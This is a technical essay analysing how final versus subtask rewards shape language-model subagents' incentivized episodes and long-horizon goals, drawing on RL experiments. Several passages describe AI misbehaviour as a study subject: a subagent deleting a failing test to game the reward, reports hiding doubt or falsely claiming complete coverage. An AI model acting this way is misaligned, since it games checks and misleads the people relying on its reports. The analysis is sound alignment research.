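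Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. This seems right for a developer who chooses among a few checkpoints. Picking one of eight checkpoints provides at most three bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning can use thousands of scored attempts. The pressure would be stronger if the developer repeated the selection many times and trained new candidates from each winner.

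Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each inherited the results of another learner's move. This lowered cooperation to near its level without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. With Q-learning, no run was mostly cooperative when the learners were swapped. The developer in the example could do the same by moving the candidates between workspaces during the week.

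Context swapping made no significant difference in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender. Some users are easier to predict than others, so selecting recommenders by accuracy also selected for changing the users. Population-based training made both the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Krueger and colleagues built these feedback effects into the simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify them but not how large they are on real platforms.

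These are early results from very simple learners. The reason REINFORCE learns to defect should also apply to language models, because it follows from the update rule. The cooperation rates in the other experiments probably don't generalize, since they depended on details such as the starting memory and the population size.

### A judge who predicts the outcome

Instead of waiting for the tests, a developer could ask a judge to predict how useful the file-finder's report will be. Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which a supervisor predicts how many gold coins an action will eventually bring and updates the model before any coins arrive. If the predictions were perfect, the gradients could be the same as if the supervisor had waited and counted the coins.

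He nevertheless leaves predicted consequences out of the incentivized episode, which includes only consequences that occur and then affect the gradients. On this definition, the file-finder's episode ends with the judge's verdict. If the orchestrator later ignores the report, that can't change the update.

But the judge can still train the subagent to serve the later task. Suppose the judge estimates a 60% chance that the tests will pass after a bare report, and a 70% chance if the report also warns about the three dependent files. Training then reinforces the warning before the orchestrator has edited anything. Carlsmith mentions this as a way that fairly short incentivized episodes might produce models that optimize over long periods.

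Rewarding predicted consequences has a different effect from rewarding actual ones when the judge is wrong. If the judge overrates confident reports, training reinforces confidence even when it sends the orchestrator to the wrong file. A final reward would correct this over enough attempts, because the tests would fail more often after misleading reports. If the judge waits for the tests and takes their result into account, the reward depends partly on actual consequences, so the episode extends to the tests.

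### The main cases

The table applies these distinctions to the file-finder. Every row except the last assumes that the developer does not also select among whole models.

| Arrangement | What changes the subagent's weights | Where the incentivized episode ends | How later results can still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen subagent | Nothing | There is none | They don't affect its weights |
| Subtask checker | Whether the report names the faulty file | At the check | Only if the check happens to favour behaviour that also helps later |
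| Judge who predicts usefulness | The judge's estimate | At the verdict | Through the prediction |
| Final reward | The test result | At the tests | Directly, until the tests |
| Workspace shared across tasks, with a final reward for each | The current task's test result | At the current task's tests | The subagent can affect later tasks, but their rewards don't reinforce its earlier actions |
| Selection among whole models | Ordinary updates, plus the choice of which model to keep | Unchanged for the updates; selection can extend the pressure to the deciding evaluation | Benefits from earlier tasks can help a model win |

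A developer can move from one row to another during training. Zhang describes Kimi K2.5's training as starting with frozen subagents and later training them jointly with the orchestrator. Kimi Team describes only frozen subagents, and the full algorithm isn't public, so it is unclear whether a joint stage took place. If it did, the subagents had no incentivized episode until then, and the length of the one they acquired would depend on the reward they received.

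The table covers only the training of the subagent's own actions. A subagent that runs on the orchestrator's trained weights may also show behavior learned in that role.

### Is the incentivized episode a confused concept?

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as a period beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The first commenter on his online post of this part of the report argues that the concept is confused, because no definition can guarantee this lack of pressure. A developer can know which events cause the updates without knowing what those updates encourage the model to care about.

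The commenter imagines a developer with excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings, who rewards any sign that the model cares about events after some date. The reward could arrive within seconds, long before that date. On Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode would be very short, and training would not directly pressure the model to care about anything after the episode ends, even though the developer designed the training to do exactly that.

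The commenter also thinks that the definition relies too heavily on the word "directly". Keeping a number x small also keeps x² small, so it makes little difference which one someone adjusts. Similarly, if good performance within an episode makes a longer-term goal more likely, then rewarding the performance creates pressure towards the goal. The commenter suggests calling the period that creates the incentive the "incentivizing episode".

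Carlsmith partly anticipates this. He accepts that a longer-term goal might earn more reward within the episode, for example because it is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for the task. He says it is then more natural to describe training as directly pressuring the model towards that goal. He still classes the goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the gradients aren't causally sensitive to the later consequences, but he admits that a precise definition might be tricky. As of September 2025, nobody had replied to the comment under the post.

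The objection seems right about the definition, which combines a claim about which consequences can change the gradients with a claim about what training encourages the model to care about. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The first claim is still useful, because a developer can usually check it by looking at the training code and the environment. The objection doesn't change the fact that, for a file-finder trained on the final reward, the consequences of its report can change its update until the tests finish.

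Given this objection, we can't infer that a model is short-sighted from the fact that its episode is short. Suppose a developer rewards the file-finder only for naming the right file, and a model that cares about repairing the program searches more carefully than one that doesn't. Training could then favour the model that cares, even though no test result ever enters an update. The developer therefore couldn't truthfully say that training had made the file-finder indifferent to whether the tests pass.

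## When does the later reward change what the subagent should do?

The longer horizon changes what the subagent should do only when the final reward and a subtask reward rank its options differently. Under a final reward, the file-finder's episode includes the tests, but the best way to help them pass may still be to name the right file and stop. In that case, switching to a subtask reward would change how quickly the file-finder learns, but not what it should learn.

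### A condition under which the rewards agree

The final reward and the subtask reward favour the same actions if a better answer from the subagent raises both the chance of final success and the subtask reward, and if the subagent can't affect anything else that matters to the outcome.

To prove this, let q(a) be the quality of the answer that results from acting in way a, r(q) the subtask reward, and f(q) the chance of final success. Both r and f are strictly increasing. For any two ways of acting, a and b,

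r(q(a)) > r(q(b)) ⇔ q(a) > q(b) ⇔ f(q(a)) > f(q(b))

so whatever scores better with the checker also makes success more likely, and vice versa.

The proof assumes that each way of acting leads to one known quality, whereas a real search may or may not find the fault. This makes no difference if answers are simply right or wrong. Let p(a) be the probability that a gives the right answer. The expected subtask reward is p(a), and the chance of final success is

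f(wrong) + p(a) × [f(right) − f(wrong)]

which rises with p(a) as long as a right answer helps at all. With the earlier pass rates of 60% after a right file name and 10% after a wrong one, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds half a point to the pass rate.

When answers are graded by quality, the later reward can change which search is better, even if higher quality always makes final success more likely. Suppose a cautious search always gives an answer of quality 0.6, and a bold search gives 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If a checker rewards the subagent with the quality score, the cautious search is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.5. But suppose the subagent is rewarded only if the final repair succeeds, which happens 80% of the time with an answer of quality 0.9, 10% with 0.6 and 5% with 0.1. Then the bold search is better, because it leads to a successful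 repair 42.5% of the time, against 10% for the cautious search.

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) studied the general version of this problem. They call a system factored if a change to any one agent raises that agent's own reward exactly when it raises the global reward. Giving every agent the global reward always satisfies this condition, but local rewards may not, even if they add up to the global reward.

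One example is a bar that is best when neither empty nor crowded. In one version, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights, only one night counts, and its total value peaks when six agents come. If the agents who come split that value equally, a seventh gains about 2.2 by coming, while the total falls by about 0.2. Too many agents therefore choose that night, and in the simulation the results got worse over time. When every agent received the full global reward, the agents reached the best outcome but took 1,250 simulated weeks, five times as long as with a difference reward. More generally, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* finds that a reward usually can't be both perfectly factored and perfectly easy to learn from.

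### Two reports

Suppose the file-finder can write one of two reports. Report A names one file in the required format, and the checker gives it 0.9. Report B also lists the files that depend on that file and explains how to reproduce the crash, but the checker gives it only 0.6 because it departs from the format. The tests pass in 50% of attempts after report A and in 70% after report B.

Let p be the probability that the file-finder writes A, and θ the log-odds of A, which is log(p/(1 − p)). If R_A and R_B are the average rewards after each report, the expected reward is J = pR_A + (1 − p)R_B, and its gradient is

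dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B)

If the file-finder currently writes each report half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the gradients are:

- subtask reward: 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.075
- final reward: 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.05

The subtask reward makes A more common and the final reward makes B more common, even though the file-finder has the same instructions and four turns in both cases.

The orchestrator may not always use the report. Suppose it uses it in one attempt out of five and otherwise finds the file itself, in which case its chance of success is the same whichever report it received. The difference in pass rates then shrinks from 20 points to 4, and the gradient from −0.05 to −0.01. The final reward still favours B, but the difference would equal its standard error after about 300 attempts with each report, instead of about 12.

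A weighted sum of the subtask reward and the final reward can favour either report. If the subtask reward has weight w and the final reward has weight 1 − w, the two incentives cancel when 0.3w = 0.2(1 − w), so the sum favours A when the subtask reward has more than 40% of the weight. If the orchestrator uses only one report in five, that threshold falls to about 12%. A developer who uses a weighted sum, as in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, could therefore extend the subagent's episode to the end of the task and still train it to write the report that is worse for the task.

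In two experiments, continued training on a local score eventually reduced success on the whole task. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) used a measure of a policy's progress directly as its reward. The reward increased during training, but the success rate rose and then fell, because some failed attempts still received a high reward. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed their delegation bonus from the share of an agent's subagents that succeeded to the number that succeeded. Agents started many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and success dropped sharply after 40 training steps. Neither experiment compared two reports from one subagent.

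### Rewards after the subroutine ends

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning faced this problem long before language models had subagents. A programmer divides a task into subroutines, and the learner works out what to do within each. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguished two kinds of optimal policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most total reward that the division into subroutines allows. A recursively optimal policy does the best it can within each subroutine, given how the subroutines below it behave, regardless of the context in which that subroutine runs.

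In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one, but the subroutine for leaving the room treats the doors as equally good and heads for the nearer one. A robot standing 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one would therefore take 8 moves to reach the goal instead of 6.

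The programmer can fix this by adding a reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one. Each subroutine still optimizes only its own reward, but the recursively optimal policy is now also hierarchically optimal. However, these values are hard to know in advance. A developer who writes a subtask reward for the file-finder has the same problem, because the right score for a report depends on what the orchestrator can do with it. Dietterich nevertheless preferred recursive optimality for his method, because a subroutine that ignores its context is easier to learn and to reuse in other tasks.

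Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aimed for hierarchical optimality instead. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain how that method splits the value of a choice u in a situation ω into three parts:

Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

Qr is the expected reward during u, Qc is the reward from then until the subroutine ends, and Qe is the reward after it ends. Dietterich's method uses only Qr and Qc. In the repair task, there is no reward until the tests run, so Qr and Qc are zero for the file-finder and Qe is the entire value of its choices. Without Qe, the file-finder would have nothing to learn from unless the developer added a subtask reward.

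This makes the earlier condition more precise. As Marthi and colleagues point out, a subroutine can ignore Qe if its choices don't affect the state it ends in, because Qe is then the same for every choice. A taxi driving to a fixed address ends up there whichever route it takes. But if the taxi also has a fuel tank, the route affects how much fuel remains, and the condition fails. In general, a subroutine needs to consider only the features of the final state that it can affect and that matter to the routine that called it.

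Ignoring the later reward can reduce the total reward slightly or severely. In one of Marthi and colleagues' taxi simulations, the learner that ignored it did only slightly worse, because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) gives a much worse case. A vehicle starts with five units of fuel in a room with a pump and has to reach a goal in the next room. Each move carries a penalty of 1, plus another 10 if the tank is empty. The recursively optimal policy leaves without refuelling and gets a total reward of −50, while the hierarchically optimal one refuels and gets 3. The paper's remedy is for the calling routine to give the subroutine more reward for ending in a more useful state. Both examples are small grid worlds with penalties that the researchers chose, so the size of the loss doesn't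 generalize, but a loss can occur for the same reason wherever a subroutine ignores how the state it leaves affects later reward.

### How the subagent affects later events

The file-finder's final state includes everything the orchestrator inherits: the report, any changed files, and any remaining time or computing budget. Each can help or harm the repair.

The later reward can most obviously change what the subagent should put in its report. The subagent might help the orchestrator by warning that three other files depend on the date parser. In a harmful report, it might name the right file but invent a reason for the crash, so that the orchestrator rewrites the wrong function. A checker that compares only file names would give both reports full marks.

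The rubric that Wu and colleagues use for their judge model separates usefulness from correctness. A report that states the right final answer without evidence counts as neutral, while one that rules out a plausible wrong answer with good evidence can count as helpful. Checking only for the right answer would reverse this ranking. The length limit also matters, because Li and colleagues' cap of 256 bytes, or about 40 English words, leaves little room for warnings about later work.

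How confident a report sounds can also affect the outcome. If the file-finder is only 60% sure, it could say so and name a second candidate, so that the orchestrator checks before rewriting anything. If it presents its guess as certain, the orchestrator might spend an hour on the wrong file. But a final reward can also favour hiding doubt. If the file-finder is nearly always right and the orchestrator wastes time whenever it sees a caveat, leaving the caveat out could raise the pass rate.

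Other agents often act on false claims. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 runs that ended with a wrong output or no answer. It found that one agent commonly formed a false belief and passed it to another in a message, and the belief then led to an action. In its sample from the Who&When dataset, fabrications took a median of 5 steps to have a visible effect, compared with 8.5 for misread observations. In 90% of the runs from Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator, there was contradicting evidence that could have exposed the error, but no agent used it.

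Overconfident reports also seem common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection. Among the reviews that missed at least one file, 52.8% explicitly claimed complete coverage, and only 19.6% admitted that coverage was incomplete. In a separate experiment with six models, using subagents increased coverage but didn't make the reports more honest. A false claim of complete coverage could keep an orchestrator from assigning the missed files to another subagent.

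A subagent's changes to files remain after it finishes. The file-finder might leave a short script that reproduces the crash, and the orchestrator can run it after every edit. It might also leave a debugging line in the date parser that changes the dates the parser returns. The final reward would discourage leaving that line if it made the tests fail more often, but a checker that reads only the report would miss it.

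The final reward can also favour harmful changes. If the file-finder has permission to edit the test suite, it could delete a test that the orchestrator would probably fail. The tests would then pass more often, even though the program would still crash. A subtask reward for naming the faulty file gives no credit for the deletion, so in this case only the longer horizon creates the incentive.

A subagent can affect the later reward by using time or resources that the rest of the task needs. The file-finder helps if it stops after two turns once the evidence is clear, because that leaves time for another round of tests. It harms the task if it uses shared test runs to confirm what it has already found. If several subagents work in parallel and the orchestrator waits for all of them, only the slowest determines the delay. With subagents that take 4, 6 and 20 steps, cutting the first to 2 steps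 saves no waiting time, while cutting the last to 10 saves 10 steps.

Li and colleagues include this sort of cost in the final reward itself. If the longest clone produces n tokens and n is above 512, the penalty is

0.2 × (1 − e^(−(n − 512)/512))

If the longest clone runs to 1,024 tokens, the reward therefore falls by about 0.13. Continuing from 512 to 1,024 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct final answer by more than about 13 percentage points. If a checker scored only the clone's own answer, any extra reasoning that made that answer more accurate would be worthwhile.

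Finally, the report can change what the orchestrator does next. The file-finder might suggest running the crashing input after the first edit, before touching the other files, which would catch a mistake early. Or it might advise the orchestrator to stop searching, which could hide a second fault. But if the orchestrator ignores everything after the file name, suggestions don't affect the tests, and training doesn't teach the file-finder to make good ones. Without useful suggestions, the orchestrator in turn doesn't learn to read them. Both agents can get stuck this way even though they share the final reward and would earn more of it if both changed.

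### What the subagent knows

The file-finder can only respond to what is in its context, which may say little about the rest of the task. If z stands for facts that the orchestrator knows and the file-finder doesn't, the value of an action is an average over those facts:

Q(h, a) = Σ_z P(z | h) Q(h, z, a)

where P(z | h) is how often each set of facts goes with the context h in training.

Suppose the file-finder doesn't know whether the orchestrator plans to edit the three dependent files. In 30% of tasks it does, and a warning about them raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points. In the other 70%, the warning is a distraction and lowers the pass rate by 2 points. Always giving the warning adds an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points, so training on the final reward favours always giving it. If only 10% of tasks involved those edits, the average effect would be −0.8 points, and training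 would favour never giving the warning.

Neither habit involves planning for the task at hand. If the file-finder had the orchestrator's plan, it could warn only in the 30% of tasks where the warning helps, which would add 3 points instead of 1.6.

The older methods pass information down in a similar way. In Marthi and colleagues' method, the calling routine gives the subroutine a function that assigns a value to each state it might end in. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer using Dietterich's framework can get hierarchical optimality where it is needed by giving a subtask the relevant facts as parameters. An orchestrator could do much the same in one sentence, by telling the file-finder that it will rewrite the faulty file and everything that depends on it.

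How much information a subagent has therefore depends partly on how the orchestrator writes its instructions. Wu and colleagues' orchestrator sends a limited objective, the relevant evidence and any unresolved constraints, but not its full history. A subagent might also infer something from the wording of its instructions or from files in the workspace. If it shares weights with the orchestrator, as in SELFCEST, it may have learned what orchestrators usually do. But it has access to what this orchestrator found in the past hour only if those findings are in its context.

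More information is useful only if the subagent has a reason to act on it. If the subtask reward depends only on the file name, training wouldn't reinforce the warning, even if the instructions described the later edits in full. The model might still give the warning because of its earlier training. With a final reward, the same information could also make harmful behaviour more precise. A file-finder that can edit the tests, and knows which ones will decide the reward, no longer has to find a change that makes them pass by chance.

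## Do trained agents act for results that come after they stop?

A final reward can make it worthwhile for a subagent to prepare for events after its run, but training might not produce that behaviour. The closest controlled test is an early one on small game-playing networks. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) studied teams whose members can leave a game before it ends.

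An agent may do something that removes it from the game but lets its teammates earn a reward later. The agent never receives that reward or observes the situation in which the team earns it, so the learning method needs another way to connect the reward to the action. This problem is called posthumous credit assignment.

### A game that requires a sacrifice

In Dungeon Escape, five agents share a room with a door, a green dragon and two pink dragons. The green dragon carries the key to the door and walks slowly towards a portal. An agent can kill it only by running into it, which removes both of them from the game and leaves the key behind. Another agent then has to take the key to the door while avoiding the pink dragons, which chase the nearest agent. If that agent reaches the door with the key, the team receives a reward of 1. If the green dragon reaches the portal before an agent kills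 it, the game ends without a reward.

Suppose the survivors escape 80% of the time once the green dragon is dead, and that if one agent waits, a teammate kills the dragon with probability q. The team's expected reward is 0.8 if the agent attacks and 0.8q if it waits, so it should attack unless a teammate is certain to do so. But attacking kills the agent. If it is trained only on rewards that arrive while it is still in the game, attacking is worth 0 and waiting is worth up to 0.8q. Each agent then learns to leave the sacrifice to someone else, and q falls as they all learn this.

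Cohen and colleagues compared three learning methods, with ten training runs each. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-gradient method, trained each agent on its own observations up to that agent's end. The other two methods, COMA and MA-POCA, use a critic that predicts the team's future reward from the whole team's observations. COMA's critic has a fixed number of inputs, so a dead agent must stay in the data until the game ends, in an absorbing state (a placeholder that no action can change). MA-POCA, which they designed, has a critic that accepts any number of agents and takes input only from those still in the game.

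With either critic, the value of an action can include rewards from after the agent's death. MA-POCA's critic learns from targets of the form

G = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ

where Vₜ₊ₙ is the critic's prediction from the observations of the agents that are active n steps later. The agent that attacked at time t needn't be one of them. The discount factor was 0.99, so if the team escaped 100 steps after the attack, the reward would still count for about 0.37.

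The PPO agents escaped about half the time, when one of them happened to bump into the green dragon. They could use the key once they saw it, but their average reward fell during training, which Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were learning to avoid the dragon. COMA learned the best policy, but slowly. MA-POCA learned the sacrifice faster, and its results varied less between runs.

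The placeholders probably slowed COMA down. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues trained networks to compute the average of two to ten numbers, with placeholders in the unused slots. The networks took longer to learn when there could be more placeholders. A network like MA-POCA's critic, which needs no placeholders, did much better.

The other new game, Baton Pass, is more like a relay. An agent collects an orb and presses a button, which creates a new orb and a new agent. Only the newest agent can collect the next orb, and the team gets a reward of 1 for each orb, up to 20. Earlier agents get in the way, and at every step the team loses 0.000125 for each agent present. With 20 agents, the penalty over 400 steps equals the reward for one orb. An agent can help by leaving through an exit, although it gets no reward for doing so. MA-POCA again did significantly better than COMA, while PPO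 converged to a worse policy.

PPO is an imperfect control because its agents also learned without a shared critic. It did worse than the other methods even in two games where no agent leaves early. A cleaner test would keep MA-POCA's critic and cut off each agent's rewards at its death. Still, cutting off later reward would teach agents to avoid the dragon, and it isn't obvious that a lack of shared information would. Krueger and colleagues' REINFORCE agents similarly defected because their updates left out the reward on the next step.

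So agents can learn behaviour that is rewarded only after they have stopped, if the learning method credits that reward to them. We can't infer that these agents had a goal concerning what happened after their deaths. Each policy was a network with two layers of 256 units that perceived the dungeon through distance readings along 15 lines of sight. A policy that runs at any green dragon would score as well as one that aims for the team's escape. Telling these policies apart would take tests in changed situations, but Cohen and colleagues measured reward only in the games they used for training.

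A subagent usually gives up less by helping the orchestrator. The file-finder stops after four turns whatever it does, so helping doesn't lose it any future reward. Training that ignores later rewards seems to have taught the PPO agents to avoid the dragon, but it wouldn't teach the file-finder to avoid helping.

### Notes for a later context

Some developers let a language model work through a long task in a series of short contexts, each of which passes some text to the next. Each context resembles a subagent's run because it ends before the outcome is known, and later contexts have access only to the text it passed on. If training applies the final reward to every context, the model should learn to write text in the early contexts that is useful in the later ones.

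*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters this way. The model reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens. For each piece, it starts a new context containing only the question, that piece and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and it writes a new memory to replace the old one. In the last context, it answers from the question and the memory alone. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and every context in the attempt gets the same advantage.

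Most of the training documents were around 28,000 tokens long, or about six pieces, and the longest had 60,000 tokens. After training, the smaller model answered 81% of test questions correctly with 7,000-token documents and 72% with 3.5-million-token documents, which required about 700 successive memories. When the original model read the documents directly, its accuracy fell from 52% at 7,000 tokens to 2% at 896,000, but documents that long don't fit into its context.

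The note-taking procedure without reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. It did better than direct reading, but its accuracy still dropped substantially as documents got longer. On a second set of questions, with shorter and denser texts, it helped only marginally or made the results worse. Training therefore added something beyond the procedure itself.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether early notes last. They put some of the facts needed for an answer at the start of the document and the rest at the end. With documents of 448,000 tokens, the facts from the start had to survive about 90 rewrites of the memory. The smaller model answered 79% of these questions correctly, compared with 77% when the facts were in random places.

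Individual examples are more mixed. In one, the model had to find where in New York City the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first piece of text didn't mention the director, but the model saved a fact about a music production team based in New York in case it became useful. In another, the model planned less well for later contexts and made room in its memory too late. Irrelevant facts already filled much of the memory when a crucial one appeared in the 289th piece. The model added it at the end, where the length limit cut it off, and tidied up the memory only about 30 pieces later.

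The higher accuracy may also come partly from the model using its notes better in the last context, since the same weights write the notes and answer the question. To separate this effect from better notes, one could have the untrained model answer from the trained model's notes.

A local reward might have taught the same skill. In most of the training data, Yu and colleagues hid the paragraphs containing the answer among distractors, so a checker could have scored each memory on whether it kept the relevant facts. They compared their model with untrained versions, other models and retrieval systems, but not with a model trained on such a score.

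### What models can do before this training

Pretrained models may write good handoffs before any training on the final reward, because they have learned from large amounts of human writing, including summaries, bug reports and notes to colleagues. So a useful handoff doesn't prove that the subagent learned this from the final reward.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) provides strong evidence that trained agents act for results that come after they stop. Its method, Delethink, makes a model reason about a problem in chunks. When the context reaches 8,000 tokens, the software deletes everything except the problem, about the first hundred tokens of reasoning, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then adds another 4,000 tokens before the next deletion, up to a total of 24,000. It writes no separate summary, so it can continue only if the end of one chunk contains what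 the next one needs. Training rewards a correct final answer and applies the resulting advantage to every chunk.

After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well on competition mathematics as one trained to reason in a single context of 24,000 tokens. But before the training, the model had already performed about as well in chunks as in a single context, without any instructions about the chunks, so the result is weak evidence that each chunk learned to write for its successor.

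Much larger models could do this too. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 questions in chunks and 159 in a single context, and Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 138 either way. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that the untrained small model doesn't detect the deletions. Ordinary reasoning often repeats its intermediate results, so the last few thousand tokens are probably enough to continue from, even if the model wrote none of them for that purpose.

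The model has more to learn from training when the chunks are shorter. When Aghajohari and colleagues cut the chunks to 2,000 tokens and carried over only 1,000, the model's accuracy started much lower and rose steadily, but stayed below that of the runs with longer chunks. The model may have learned to end each chunk with more useful text. It may also have become better at mathematics in general, since the same reward trains both skills.

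Crosswords would make a better test than mathematics, the only subject Aghajohari and colleagues trained on. The solver has to remember words it found long ago, and the deletions can remove them. Without this training, large models working in chunks remained competitive on crosswords but showed the limits of their default behaviour. If training on a final reward removed those limits, pretraining would be a less likely explanation for the result.

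### Turning off the reward for summaries

Another way to deal with this confound is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the final reward applies to the handoff. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that repair software and carry out terminal tasks. When the context is nearly full, the agent writes a summary, and a fresh context continues from the summary and the last two turns. This can happen up to three times per task. The only reward is for the final result.

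In the control, training skips the summary tokens but applies the final reward to everything else the agent writes. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Version | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
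| Before training, no summaries | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| Before training, with summaries | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Final reward on everything except summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Final reward on everything | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Rewarding the summaries gave better results in all four comparisons. On Terminal-Bench the gains were 7.8 and 4.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench they were 1.5 and 1.9 points, which is similar to the variation between repeated evaluations. Each figure is an average over three evaluations, but the repeated evaluations don't show how much the results would change if Li, Hou and colleagues repeated the training.

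GLM-4.5-Air's summaries also became longer and more detailed during training when the reward applied to them, and shorter in the control. The agent with rewarded summaries made fewer tool calls than the control, perhaps because it had less to look up again. These results are probably the best evidence from language models that a final reward changes what a model writes in an early context for a later one. But part of the effect may be a general tendency to write more, because the agent's reasoning also got longer with rewarded summaries and shorter in the control.

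Pretraining still matters a great deal. In another experiment, Li, Hou and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash without further training as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. Switching from its own summaries to those from Qwen3.5-27B added 5 points without any training on this agent's results, compared with 5.5 points from the full training method.

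The results also depended on how training distributed credit among contexts. A version that gave every context the same group-relative advantage raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy only from 59.8% to 61.8% on SWE-bench and left it at 21.3% on Terminal-Bench. The full method instead uses a critic and scales down the credit for each context according to how many tokens come after it. Without this scaling, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on SWE-bench and 3.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

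According to Li, Hou and colleagues, the method is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Some large models therefore learn from rewards that arrive after the context that produced the rewarded text has ended.

Unlike the file-finder's report, these summaries are written entirely to prepare for the next context. The agent is instructed to preserve the goal, the completed actions, any unresolved errors and plausible next steps, whereas the file-finder is only asked to name a file. A final reward that improves a requested handoff may not teach a subagent to add a warning that nobody asked for.

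### Adding a reward for the handoff

The control in *CompactionRL* gives the summaries no reward, so it can't show whether a local reward would have worked as well. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) come closer to testing this in *RECAP*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that also summarizes its context when it fills up, and gave each summary its own reward in addition to the final reward.

A summary scores well under this extra reward if the agent goes on to act as it would have with the full history. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to a possible next token after reading the summary, and q the probability it would give with the full history. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the KL divergence, a sum over all possible next tokens:

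D = Σ p log(p/q)

D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and increases as the difference between them grows. The software adds up D over the agent's later actions, until the next summary or the end of the task, and the summary's reward is the negative of this total.

The extra reward therefore depends on events after the summary, but not directly on whether the task succeeds. It can conflict with the final reward. If the full history would lead the agent to repeat a mistake, a summary scores well if it leads to the same mistake, even though preventing the mistake would earn a higher final reward.

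Jiang and colleagues also tested a second signal, which trains the agent to act after a summary as it would have with the full history. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on BrowseComp-Plus (a set of research questions) and SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Final reward | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Final reward and summary reward | 56.7 | 47.9 |
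| Final reward and signal for later actions | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| All three | 62.8 | 51.1 |

Without the signal for later actions, adding the summary reward changed accuracy by −1.5 and +1.1 points, which could easily be noise. The summary reward seems to have helped only when combined with that signal, possibly because a better summary is of limited use until the agent learns to act on it in the next context. Every trained version kept the final reward, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from the summary reward alone.

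The results give a rough idea of how well the final reward trains handoffs. Jiang and colleagues also tested the model with a 128,000-token context, which needs no summaries. Before training, relying on summaries lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.0 points on SWE-bench. After both versions had trained on the final reward, the gap narrowed to 5.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus but widened to 8.7 points on SWE-bench.

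So the final reward may have improved the handoffs on research questions, but there is no sign that it improved them on software tasks. Software tasks took about 159 tool calls per attempt, compared with 23 for research questions, which makes it harder to work out how much each summary contributed. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two versions may also have learned different amounts about the tasks themselves, and the accuracies vary by a few points between evaluations.

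*CompactionRL* and *RECAP* let the agent write its own summaries. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) uses a separate manager to control what stays in the agent's context, which is more like a subagent with its own weights. The manager's reward also combines the quality of the agent's final answer with scores for individual steps, such as a penalty for letting the context grow beyond its limit. If all attempts in a group end equally well, the manager learns only from the step scores.

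### A direct comparison

None of these experiments compares a subagent trained only on a subtask reward with the same subagent trained only on the final reward. Zeng and colleagues' control run with voters comes fairly close, but both rewards mostly favour a correct answer to the whole problem. SELFCEST's clones have narrow subtasks, but Li and colleagues trained them only on the final reward.

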